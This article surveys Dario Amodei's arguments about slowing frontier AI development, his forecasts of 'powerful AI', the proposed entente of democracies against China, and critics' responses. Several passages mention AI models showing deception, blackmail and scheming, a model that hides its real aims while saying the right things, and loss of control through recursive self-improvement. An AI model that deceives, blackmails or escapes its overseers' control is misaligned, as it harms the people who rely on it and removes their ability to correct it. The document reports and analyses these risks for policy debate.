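# Dario Amodei on slowing AI development and the race with China

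## Dario Amodei, Anthropic and the question of pace

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, a San Francisco company founded in 2021 that makes Claude, a family of AI models. People use Claude to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading American builders of such systems. Amodei is also one of the industry's best-known voices on the dangers of AI. He has put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI at between 10% and 25%, and in 2026 he began to argue publicly that the whole industry should slow down. He also holds that democracies must not let authoritarian states, especially China, build powerful AI first. The two aims conflict, because a company or country that slows down gives its rivals time to catch up.

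### From biology to Anthropic

Amodei took a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton and, as he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), hoped to find treatments for diseases that had affected his family and himself. He moved into AI in 2014 because he was convinced it would eventually speed up that work more than anything else could. By 2016 he was also working on the risks of AI and asking himself whether to stay in the field. He concluded that the risk depends on how people build AI and how societies govern it, so a careful developer can reduce it. Much of what he has since argued about pace rests on that premise. Someone who thinks nobody can build very powerful AI safely would see little benefit in having a careful company at the front of the field.

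After short spells at the Chinese internet company Baidu and at Google, Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, when it was a small non-profit laboratory. He led the teams behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models in ChatGPT, and became vice president of research. A Wall Street Journal account, republished by To Vima in 2026 and based on interviews with current and former employees and people close to the leaders, describes a 2017 episode that foreshadows his later views on China. An adviser Amodei had hired suggested to OpenAI's leaders that the laboratory could help AI companies, and eventually the US government, work towards an international regime for advanced AI. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, saw this as a way to raise money by selling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks, to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which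 include Russia and China. Amodei thought the idea was close to treason and considered quitting.

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues. Worry about safety was one reason, though the Journal's reporters also describe years of quarrels over power and credit. In a long memo from his last weeks there, Amodei distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, from "public good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of advanced AI. He wrote that the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei admitted in February 2026 that the company struggled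 to reconcile safety with profits.

### The technical terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in early 2023 but stopped being one long ago. Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model predicts missing pieces of a vast body of text and other data. A program adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the predictions improve. In later stages, the developer teaches the model to hold a conversation, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. All of this takes compute, meaning chips and computing time.

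Scaling means making models more capable by training them with more compute and data. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) recounts the founders' early work on the idea. In the mid-2010s, some of them noticed that larger systems were consistently smarter. They plotted the compute that went into the largest models and found that it was growing tenfold a year. In 2019, several of them worked out "scaling laws", regularities that let developers forecast how much a model will improve with greater size and more data. Partly because of those results, the same team built GPT-3, which has more than 173 billion parameters. Better algorithms also help, but if capability depends so reliably on compute and data, a rival with enough money and chips can get much of the way to the frontier without a conceptual breakthrough.

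Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably act as its developers intend. Anthropic compares people who supervise a system more capable than themselves to a chess novice, who cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. In 2023 the company wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. It left open how hard the problem would be. Existing methods might be nearly enough, success might take a large scientific effort, or the problem might have no solution, in which case nobody should build very advanced AI. A slowdown would help little if alignment is easy, and would help most if the outcome depends on research. If alignment is impossible, a slowdown would only postpone a disaster unless developers stop.

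Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means using AI models to build better AI models, which then help to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes its full form, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic had not reached that point. By May 2026, though, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says the second figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and ignore quality. People still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust.

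If models took over those choices too, the supply of compute would largely set the speed of progress, and human staff would mostly check the work. Small alignment failures might then compound as each model built the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lost control. Anthropic also allows for a better outcome, in which models are aligned and capable enough to find safety methods that people have missed. The case for slowing down depends most on this part of Anthropic's forecast, which is also the part the company is least certain about.

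### The Race to the Top

In 2023 Anthropic's main reason for building frontier models despite these worries was research. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers limited to small models would study the wrong thing. The company acknowledged that safety-minded research could itself hasten the arrival of dangerous technology. It wrote that it "might prefer" a transition spread over centuries, but that it had to prepare for the future it expected. Anthropic had already faced this trade-off with its first chatbot. Perrigo recounts in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* that in the summer of 2022 Amodei had a chatbot far more powerful than any he had seen, and worried about what its release might set off. Anthropic kept this first Claude for safety research,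 and began to offer it to customers once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

Amodei's other answer is what he calls the Race to the Top, in which a successful company with good safety practices pushes its competitors to adopt them. In his November 2026 essay, he writes that other companies can use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, that responsible practices attract talented staff and so give competitors a reason to match them, and that detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry. He gives most space to recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's practices, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He rejects a common reading of "Race to the Top", that it means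 rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Some outside evidence supports the theory. TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic was the first laboratory to commit to safety measures in proportion to a new model's risks before training it, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later made similar commitments. Amodei predicts this kind of imitation, but governments were also pressing for such policies at the time, and copying a written policy is easier than keeping to it. The recruitment story rests on his own experience. Not everyone accepts that Anthropic's influence is benign. In a statement to Fortune (2025), the chipmaker Nvidia accused Amodei of lobbying for "regulatory capture" against open-source AI and said that this was no "race to the top". Nvidia had a stake in the dispute, since Anthropic was also campaigning for limits on exports of the advanced chips that Nvidia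 sells.

Amodei names a harder difficulty with the Race to the Top. The strategy works better for the leading company, which has more influence over others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". It therefore gives a company a reason to stay ahead, but staying ahead leaves everyone less time for safety work. Amodei concedes that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly and made many mistakes, but says it has at times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He judges that its record vindicates the strategy overall. His test is whether the total risk from AI is lower than it would have been if Anthropic had never existed, which nobody can observe. One can count the safety policies that spread, and perhaps estimate how much competition from Anthropic sped up its rivals, but there is no common unit for weighing the two effects. Anthropic also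 benefits commercially from the conclusion that it should lead.

### The pause letter of March 2023

Other people who feared the same dangers wanted developers to pause. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human existence, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a halt of at least six months to the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. Work on existing systems could continue. The signatories wrote "That point is now" in response to OpenAI's recent statement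 that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of compute for new models.

More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter. The Decoder listed Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind among the early signatories. Amodei did not sign, and neither did Sam Altman of OpenAI or Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis later explained that only the signatories would have stopped, that a useful pause needed the whole world including China, and that nobody could monitor one. The letter's demand for verification and government action answered some of these objections in principle, but in 2023 there were no inspectors or agreed methods to put it into effect.

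Amodei (2026) gave a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay calling for a slower pace. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have done little with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment risks was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. On this view, the value of a delay depends on when it comes. The objection addresses only part of the letter, because its signatories also wanted time to set up regulators, audits and liability rules, and governments could have begun that work without more capable models.

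No laboratory paused. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Amodei agrees that this pressure is real but, unlike Tegmark, thinks a competing company can do a good deal to counteract it.

### Slowing down alone

A developer that slows down alone may reduce one risk and raise another. Its next model arrives later and after more safety work, but its competitors keep going, and the most capable model in the world may soon belong to someone less careful. Suppose a company is nine months ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival's speed does not change. A six-month halt leaves the company three months ahead, while a year's halt leaves it three months behind, with less influence over other developers. The same reasoning applies to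 countries, where Amodei thinks the stakes are higher because the rival he has in mind is an authoritarian government.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that one that merely let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". A pause by one laboratory would do little except change who was in front. For a pause to be worthwhile, several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Checking is difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. A developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

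The strength of this argument depends on disputed facts. It assumes that the runner-up is close behind, is less careful than the leader, and would keep its speed. The last assumption conflicts with Amodei's admission that being ahead accelerates the field, since a leader that eases off should then slow the others somewhat too. A leading company that stopped and published its reasons might also change what governments are willing to do, an effect that a simple count of months leaves out. These points don't make a lone pause safe, but they do mean that its downside has to be estimated, and that a small slowdown by a company with a comfortable lead may do very little harm.

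By December 2026 Amodei wanted frontier AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, but not stop it, so that safety work could keep up. He opposed a pause by the United States alone. AsiaOne reported in *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) that he supported a pause only if it was global and included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but thought it was worth trying. He considered a global slowdown more realistic, with democracies constraining China through security measures and export controls, and China limiting its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party.

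## The forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

How much a slowdown would achieve, and how much a country would risk by falling behind, both depend on what AI will be able to do and when. In October 2024, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what could go right with AI. He dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence", so he wrote instead of "powerful AI" and defined it. He repeated the definition word for word fifteen months later in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers.

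### What counts as powerful AI

Powerful AI in this sense would probably resemble today's language models in form. It would have these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- It can use everything a person working remotely would use, including text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, and it does all this better than the most capable humans.
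- It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory could design its own.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

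Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A model that matched a competent professional at every desk job would transform the economy but still fall short of this description. The number of copies and their speed matter as much as their intelligence. At ten times human speed, a copy would finish a year's desk work in about five weeks, and at a hundred times in under four days. Since the computers used for training can also run the copies, a developer would have millions of these workers almost as soon as it finished training the model.

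Amodei doesn't expect powerful AI to change the world immediately, because cells take time to grow, hardware takes time to build, and drug trials need patients. He estimates that it could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, but he is very sceptical that it could fit a century of progress into one year.

### When he expects it

The 2024 essay gave a date almost in passing, and Amodei and Anthropic returned to the question often over the next fifteen months. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei's January 2025 essay about a Chinese AI company and the chip trade, gave a date, as did Anthropic's February statement on the AI Action Summit in Paris and its March advice to the White House. Amodei also addressed the question in person, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March and on a Davos panel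 in January 2026 that the World Economic Forum released as a podcast.

| Date | Source | Exact words | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, essay on AI's benefits | "could come as early as 2026" | 2026 at the earliest, possibly much later |
| January 2025 | Amodei, essay on chips | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | 2026 or 2027 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, Paris statement | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" | 2026 or 2027, with 2030 as the outer limit |
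| 10 March 2025 | Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations | "another two years, three years, maybe four years" | 2027 to 2029 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, advice to the White House | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| January 2026 | Amodei at Davos, World Economic Forum | "maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer than that" | 2027 to early 2028, or slightly later |
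| January 2026 | Amodei, essay on AI's risks | "as little as 1–2 years away" | 2027 or early 2028 at the earliest |

These forecasts predict different levels of AI. The January 2025 essay gave a date for AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, which is a lower bar than Nobel level. The company's advice to the White House cited *Machines of Loving Grace* as its source, but that essay had said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. The advice presented this possibility as an expectation. In the same month, Amodei said that it might not come until 2029 and put his confidence at 70% or 80%. Officials who read only the advice therefore got a narrower and more confident forecast than Amodei was giving in public.

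By January 2026, Amodei's forecast had slipped by about a year. Asked at Davos whether he stood by 2026 or 2027, he replied that he didn't think the date would be "that far off". In an essay that month, he wrote that powerful AI had a decent chance of arriving within one to two years and "a very strong chance" of arriving within the next few. He added that its effects on society might take a few years longer, which is how he could expect AI that outperforms everyone in as little as one or two years and still hold to his 2025 prediction that AI might displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five.

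Amodei also made two forecasts about software. At the Council on Foreign Relations he said that in three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all" of it. Programmers would still decide what to build, choose the overall design and judge whether it was secure. At Davos he went further, saying that a model might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of what software engineers do, from start to finish.

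### How AI would speed up AI

Amodei bases the forecast partly on extrapolation. For a decade, models have improved steadily as developers added compute and data, and he thinks that if this continues, AI must overtake people at essentially everything within a few years. In March 2025 he estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, while spending on the most capable models was rising about tenfold. If the two rates simply multiplied, developers' effective training power would grow roughly fortyfold a year.

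The other part is the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement, which is why the forecasts about code matter. A model that programs well lets researchers set up experiments sooner, and one that can also do research can help choose and interpret them. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was already "substantially accelerating" Anthropic's progress in this way, and that in one to two years one generation of models might be building the next without human help.

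Amodei acknowledged at Davos that AI cannot speed up every part of the loop. Chips take time to manufacture, and a training run takes time however quickly engineers prepare it. Suppose programming takes up half the time needed to produce a new model, and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole process then takes 55% as long as before, so progress is less than twice as fast. For a much larger gain, AI would also have to take over research decisions and find ways to learn more from each experiment.

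Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who sat beside him, was more cautious. He kept to his estimate of a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. He said programming and mathematics are easier to automate because answers can be checked quickly, whereas a chemist may have to make a compound to test a prediction about it. Hassabis also thought that AI still couldn't come up with a good question or theory, and that closing the loop in some fields might first require artificial general intelligence. Amodei attributed their disagreement about dates to different views of how fast the loop would close on coding.

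### The record by December 2026

Events have borne Amodei out most clearly in mathematics. His definition includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November OpenAI settled how fast computers can multiply very large grids of numbers, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). This result was also formalised in Lean, and many researchers had expected a different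 answer.

These proofs show that AI can now do original work at the highest level in at least one field. They do less to settle the argument with Hassabis, because he had already named mathematics as one of the easier fields to automate. Moshkovitz's remark does count against Hassabis's doubts about creativity, however. Biology, where Amodei's hopes are greatest, remains the harder test because the experiments take time.

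The forecast about code has fared worse. It was due by September 2025, and Fortune (2025) took it to mean that AI would write 90% of "all the code produced". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores prominent predictions, marks it as missed. A kinder reading limits the forecast to companies like Amodei's own. In January 2026, four months after the deadline, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, though the company may have reached that level earlier. Anthropic later gave a lower figure of more than 80% for May 2026, which probably measures something different. By either figure, Amodei was roughly right about the direction at Anthropic but too early about other companies, and his forecast of "essentially all" code by March 2026 was too early even for Anthropic.

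Amodei's Davos forecast about software engineering runs until January 2027. As he points out, writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Engineers also test programs, manage computing resources and revise products. As of June 2026, people still made the main research decisions at Anthropic.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a broader measure of useful work. AI agents are given real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators count how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of the next models in Anthropic's comparison, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The rise is very fast, but a model that falls short of an ordinary freelancer on nearly three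 in five projects does not meet a definition that requires it to beat the best people alive.

The length of tasks that AI can complete alone supports the same conclusion. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei cited a finding by METR, an organisation that measures this, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans about four hours with 50% reliability. By April the best models had reached three hours at 80% reliability, a level that most forecasters had expected only at the end of the year. Powerful AI would have to work alone for days or weeks.

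No public model met the whole definition in early December 2026. That is consistent with the October 2024 wording, "could come as early as 2026", which rules out very little. The more specific date in the advice to the White House had only a few months left, and the range Amodei gave at the Council on Foreign Relations had not yet begun. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", though he might not have predicted the specific direction that code took. Two years is a modest margin for a forecast about a new technology, but it is as long as the entire wait he was predicting by then.

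### Other forecasters

Most other people's predictions over the same period were less accurate, and they expected too little progress rather than too much. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions against events. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well. By that rule, AI should have been writing 90% of code some time between September 2025 and September 2026.

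Todd's own forecasts were among those that proved too conservative. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they passed that figure by July.

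This gives some reason to take Amodei's dates seriously. The head of an AI company gains from short forecasts, which attract investors and staff, so an outsider might reasonably discount them. On Todd's evidence, correcting for this would have meant adding months to the forecasts rather than decades. But the scores mostly concern benchmarks, revenue and other things that were easy to measure within two years, and being right about a mathematics benchmark is weak evidence about when AI will surpass the best people in most fields. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

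Many informed people still expect a far longer wait. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels of experts and superforecasters when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters. Both medians are conditional on it happening this century, so they would be later if they included the chance that it doesn't.

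The milestones differ, which explains some of the gap. Amodei's requires greater skill, but only in most relevant fields, while the panel's covers every occupation, so one that is hard to automate could delay the date for years. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which might have changed some members' forecasts. Still, wording alone can't explain a difference of about twenty years. Amodei expects AI's progress in coding and research to accelerate further progress and spread to everything else. The panel's late dates are more plausible if that feedback is weak, or if the last parts of many jobs prove much harder to automate than the first.

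### Little time and a valuable lead

If Amodei's dates are about right, researchers have very little time left to learn how to control powerful AI. With two years to go, a six-month slowdown adds a quarter to the time available for safety work. If the median expert on the institute's panel is right and 24 years remain, the same six months adds about 2%. A delay is therefore more valuable if powerful AI is close, especially if researchers can use it to study models that already resemble the dangerous ones.

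They also make it worse to fall behind. If one country is six months ahead of another and AI ability, on some measure, doubles every year in both, the leader's models are about 1.4 times as good as the follower's. If ability grows tenfold every year, they are more than three times as good. The same six-month lead therefore means a much larger gap in what each country can do when progress is faster. The feedback loop could widen that gap further, because the leader would have better models for building the next ones.

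Amodei thinks the advantage would reach well beyond science. Speaking to ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, he compared powerful AI to the sudden appearance of a country of 10 million people, each Nobel-level in any field. Such a country would speed up its owner's economy and research, and could analyse intelligence or control swarms of drones. In his January 2026 essay, he raised the population to 50 million and imagined it taking ten mental steps for every one the rest of the world takes. He estimates that each year with powerful AI would produce about ten years of ordinary progress in biology. If weapons research sped up as much, a six-month head start would amount to about five years of ordinary progress.

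In its Paris statement of February 2025, Anthropic argued from a single short forecast that democracies must keep the lead in AI and that governments must pay more attention to the risk of losing control of it. Amodei's October 2024 proposal for a coalition of democracies that stays ahead is based on the first conclusion, and his later calls for a slower pace are based on the second. If the forecast is right, a delay would do both more good and more harm, so the forecast alone doesn't show which conclusion should take priority. That depends on how likely each danger is, how large the lead is, and whether the rival would slow down too.

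Amodei's own remarks about physical limits somewhat weaken the case for keeping a lead. A country of geniuses would design a better drone quickly, but its owner would still need factories, materials and months of testing before it had an army of them. A rival six months behind could use that time to catch up, or could steal the finished model instead of training its own. The same limits do much less to protect people from a model that its developers cannot control, because it could do serious damage through computers that already exist. If powerful AI arrives as soon as Amodei expects but takes years to change the balance of military power, a delay of a few months for safety work would weaken a country's position less than his arguments about national power suggest.

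## October 2024, a coalition of democracies that stays ahead

When Amodei described powerful AI in October 2024, he also proposed a way for democracies to get it first and use their advantage. He is less confident about peace and freedom than about medicine, because he sees structural reasons for AI to improve health and reduce poverty but none for it to favour democracy. Both sides in a political conflict can use the same technology, and AI seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on. He also doesn't expect prosperity to solve the problem. American policymakers once thought China would liberalise as trade made it richer, but it didn't. He concludes that democracies must be stronger than autocracies when powerful AI arrives. Otherwise autocracies might overpower them, and nobody could stop autocrats from using AI against their own people.

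### The entente strategy

An entente is a friendly understanding between states. Amodei took the word from the title of a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American think tank, and called the plan his "current guess" at the best approach. It has six steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its own supply chain for AI.
2. It scales quickly, so that its models stay ahead.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and to the equipment that makes them. The resulting advantage may be only temporary.
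4. It uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei calls this the stick.
5. It offers the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries, in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. This is the carrot.
6. As the coalition grows, its worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by taking the same bargain, which means they stop competing with democracies, receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

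Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the US programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries from the 1950s. At best, he writes, the result could be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival. The coalition could then use its better AI to counter autocrats' propaganda and give their citizens information that no censor could block. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI with superhuman skill at the methods of Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

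*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the essay, treats chip restrictions as a familiar part of the plan, since governments had already begun to impose them. But its writer had not previously seen in print the idea of using AI's benefits to persuade autocracies to stop competing, and then using the same technology to defeat their censorship.

The plan includes scaling quickly, so the coalition can slow down only if its lead is long enough to give up part of it for safety. The plan also depends on the lead in AI becoming lasting power, rivals yielding instead of escalating, and democracies using their advantage well. Amodei acknowledges that this is difficult and says it will take close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, and "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to threaten and when to offer benefits.

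### From a lead to lasting power

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, questions what "lead" means. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough military and technological strength to deter an attack. But he objects that Amodei does not explain how a Chinese lead in AI would result in Chinese military domination.

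One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while another uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only when it lets one side do something that the other cannot prevent. His example is a Chinese system that can attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems cannot detect, counter or recover from. Even then, he would ask whether the system works reliably outside a test, whether China can deploy it at scale, and whether the advantage outlasts the next model release.

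Amodei had supplied some of the missing steps in January 2026. He considered the objection that defences will improve along with weapons, with drones stopping drones and better cyberdefence stopping better cyberattacks. He replied that such defences will work only for a country with comparably powerful AI, which makes the balance of power in AI decisive. He then argued that this balance might not hold, because recursive self-improvement could give the leader an advantage that nobody could overcome. He had been less worried about this when he proposed the entente. He wrote in a footnote to the 2024 essay that AI would probably help to create better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit it.

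The feedback loop doesn't by itself make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose two countries have equal resources and follow the same path, one six months behind the other. The follower reaches each stage six months after the leader, however fast progress becomes. The difference in ability at any one moment may become enormous, but it lasts only if the follower has less compute or the leader uses those six months to do something the follower cannot undo. That is why denying chips is so important to the plan. It also means that a lead measured in months would secure an "eternal 1991" only if the coalition were prepared to use it against its rivals in time.

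A country facing conquest could threaten to use nuclear weapons, which limits what any lead in AI could achieve, but Amodei isn't sure that this threat would still work. Powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. An aggressor might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. Amodei concedes that these things may not be feasible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't establish how large a lead would be dangerous. A government would need to know that before deciding how much safety to give up to avoid falling behind.

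### Whether the winner controls its AI

A lead in AI gives a country power only if the country controls the AI. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a post published the same month as Amodei's essay, Max Tegmark, who had organised the 2023 pause letter, challenged the assumption that it would. He takes "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). If the West races, he argues, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" rather than an ordinary arms race because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so everyone, including the winner, would lose if anyone built it.

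Tegmark doubts that safety research will catch up. He writes that most alignment work trains models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. A committed Nazi could meet the first standard by learning never to reveal his views. Tegmark also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, software tools and other systems, and thinks research on controlling such combinations has barely begun. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan.

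Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which people can control and which helps with specific goals, such as drug discovery or safer driving. Countries would let companies develop it at full speed, subject to national safety standards. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give a numerical guarantee of safety, as jet engine makers must for failure rates. He thinks the United States and China would adopt such rules out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and could then press other countries to follow.

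If both governments shared Tegmark's view of the danger, neither would want to race, and they would hardly need to trust each other. The problem is a government that wrongly believes it can control AGI. Tegmark's proposal therefore depends on persuading leaders in both countries of a view that even Amodei, who takes the danger seriously, doesn't accept.

Amodei set out his disagreement in January 2026, though not as a reply to Tegmark. He rejects the idea that training inevitably produces AI that seeks power. He thinks people who hold this view mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof, and wrongly assume that a model will pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically more complicated, and that they pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from pretraining text. But he also writes that models have shown deception, blackmail and scheming,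 that training them is more an art than a science, and that misalignment is a real risk. These concessions support much of Tegmark's case, but they don't establish that a race would almost certainly end in disaster. That conclusion rests mostly on Tegmark's own reading of a young field.

A reader who commented on Tegmark's post suggested that the central question is whether losing control of AI is more likely, or worse, than permanent authoritarian rule. People who agree on the probabilities could still disagree about whether to race, because they may differ on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race carries a 20% chance that people lose control of AI and a 5% chance that an autocracy comes to dominate the world, while a slower approach carries chances of 10% and 20%. If the two disasters are equally bad, racing is better, with a total risk of 25% against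 30%. If losing control is twice as bad, the slower approach is better, with a weighted total of 40 against 45.

### How a rival might respond

The entente strategy is meant to end with adversaries accepting that they have lost. Scholars of international relations describe a "security dilemma", in which one state arms to protect itself, a second can't tell whether the first is preparing to defend or attack and so arms too, and both end up less safe. The magazine Current Affairs criticised Amodei's January 2026 essay for ignoring this problem. It also objected to his dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It argued that repression at home doesn't make a government a threat to other countries, and that it is better to ask whether the government behaves aggressively abroad.

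China would have reason to oppose the entente even if it understood the plan perfectly. A Chinese official who read the 2024 essay would correctly conclude that the coalition wanted to gain military superiority over China, isolate its government if it refused to cooperate, and get around its censors. In January 2026 Amodei added that democracies should help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". In return for better medicine and faster growth, the Communist Party would have to stop competing and perhaps give up its control of information, on which its rule partly depends. It would also have little means of enforcing the bargain once it was the weaker side. Amodei has also expressed doubts about nuclear deterrence, and if powerful AI could find submarines and disable warning satellites, an American lead would endanger China's deterrent too.

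A government in that position might act before the lead became decisive. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort. He writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". China might also work harder to catch up. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb in those years rather than yielding or attacking.

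In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other. Faster development would shorten that period, so it wouldn't necessarily make conflict more likely. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that rapid development is already leading to cut corners and could bring catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict. Kreps's argument is most convincing if the uncertainty ends with the two sides roughly equal. A side that discovers it is about to fall permanently behind could have a reason to attack.

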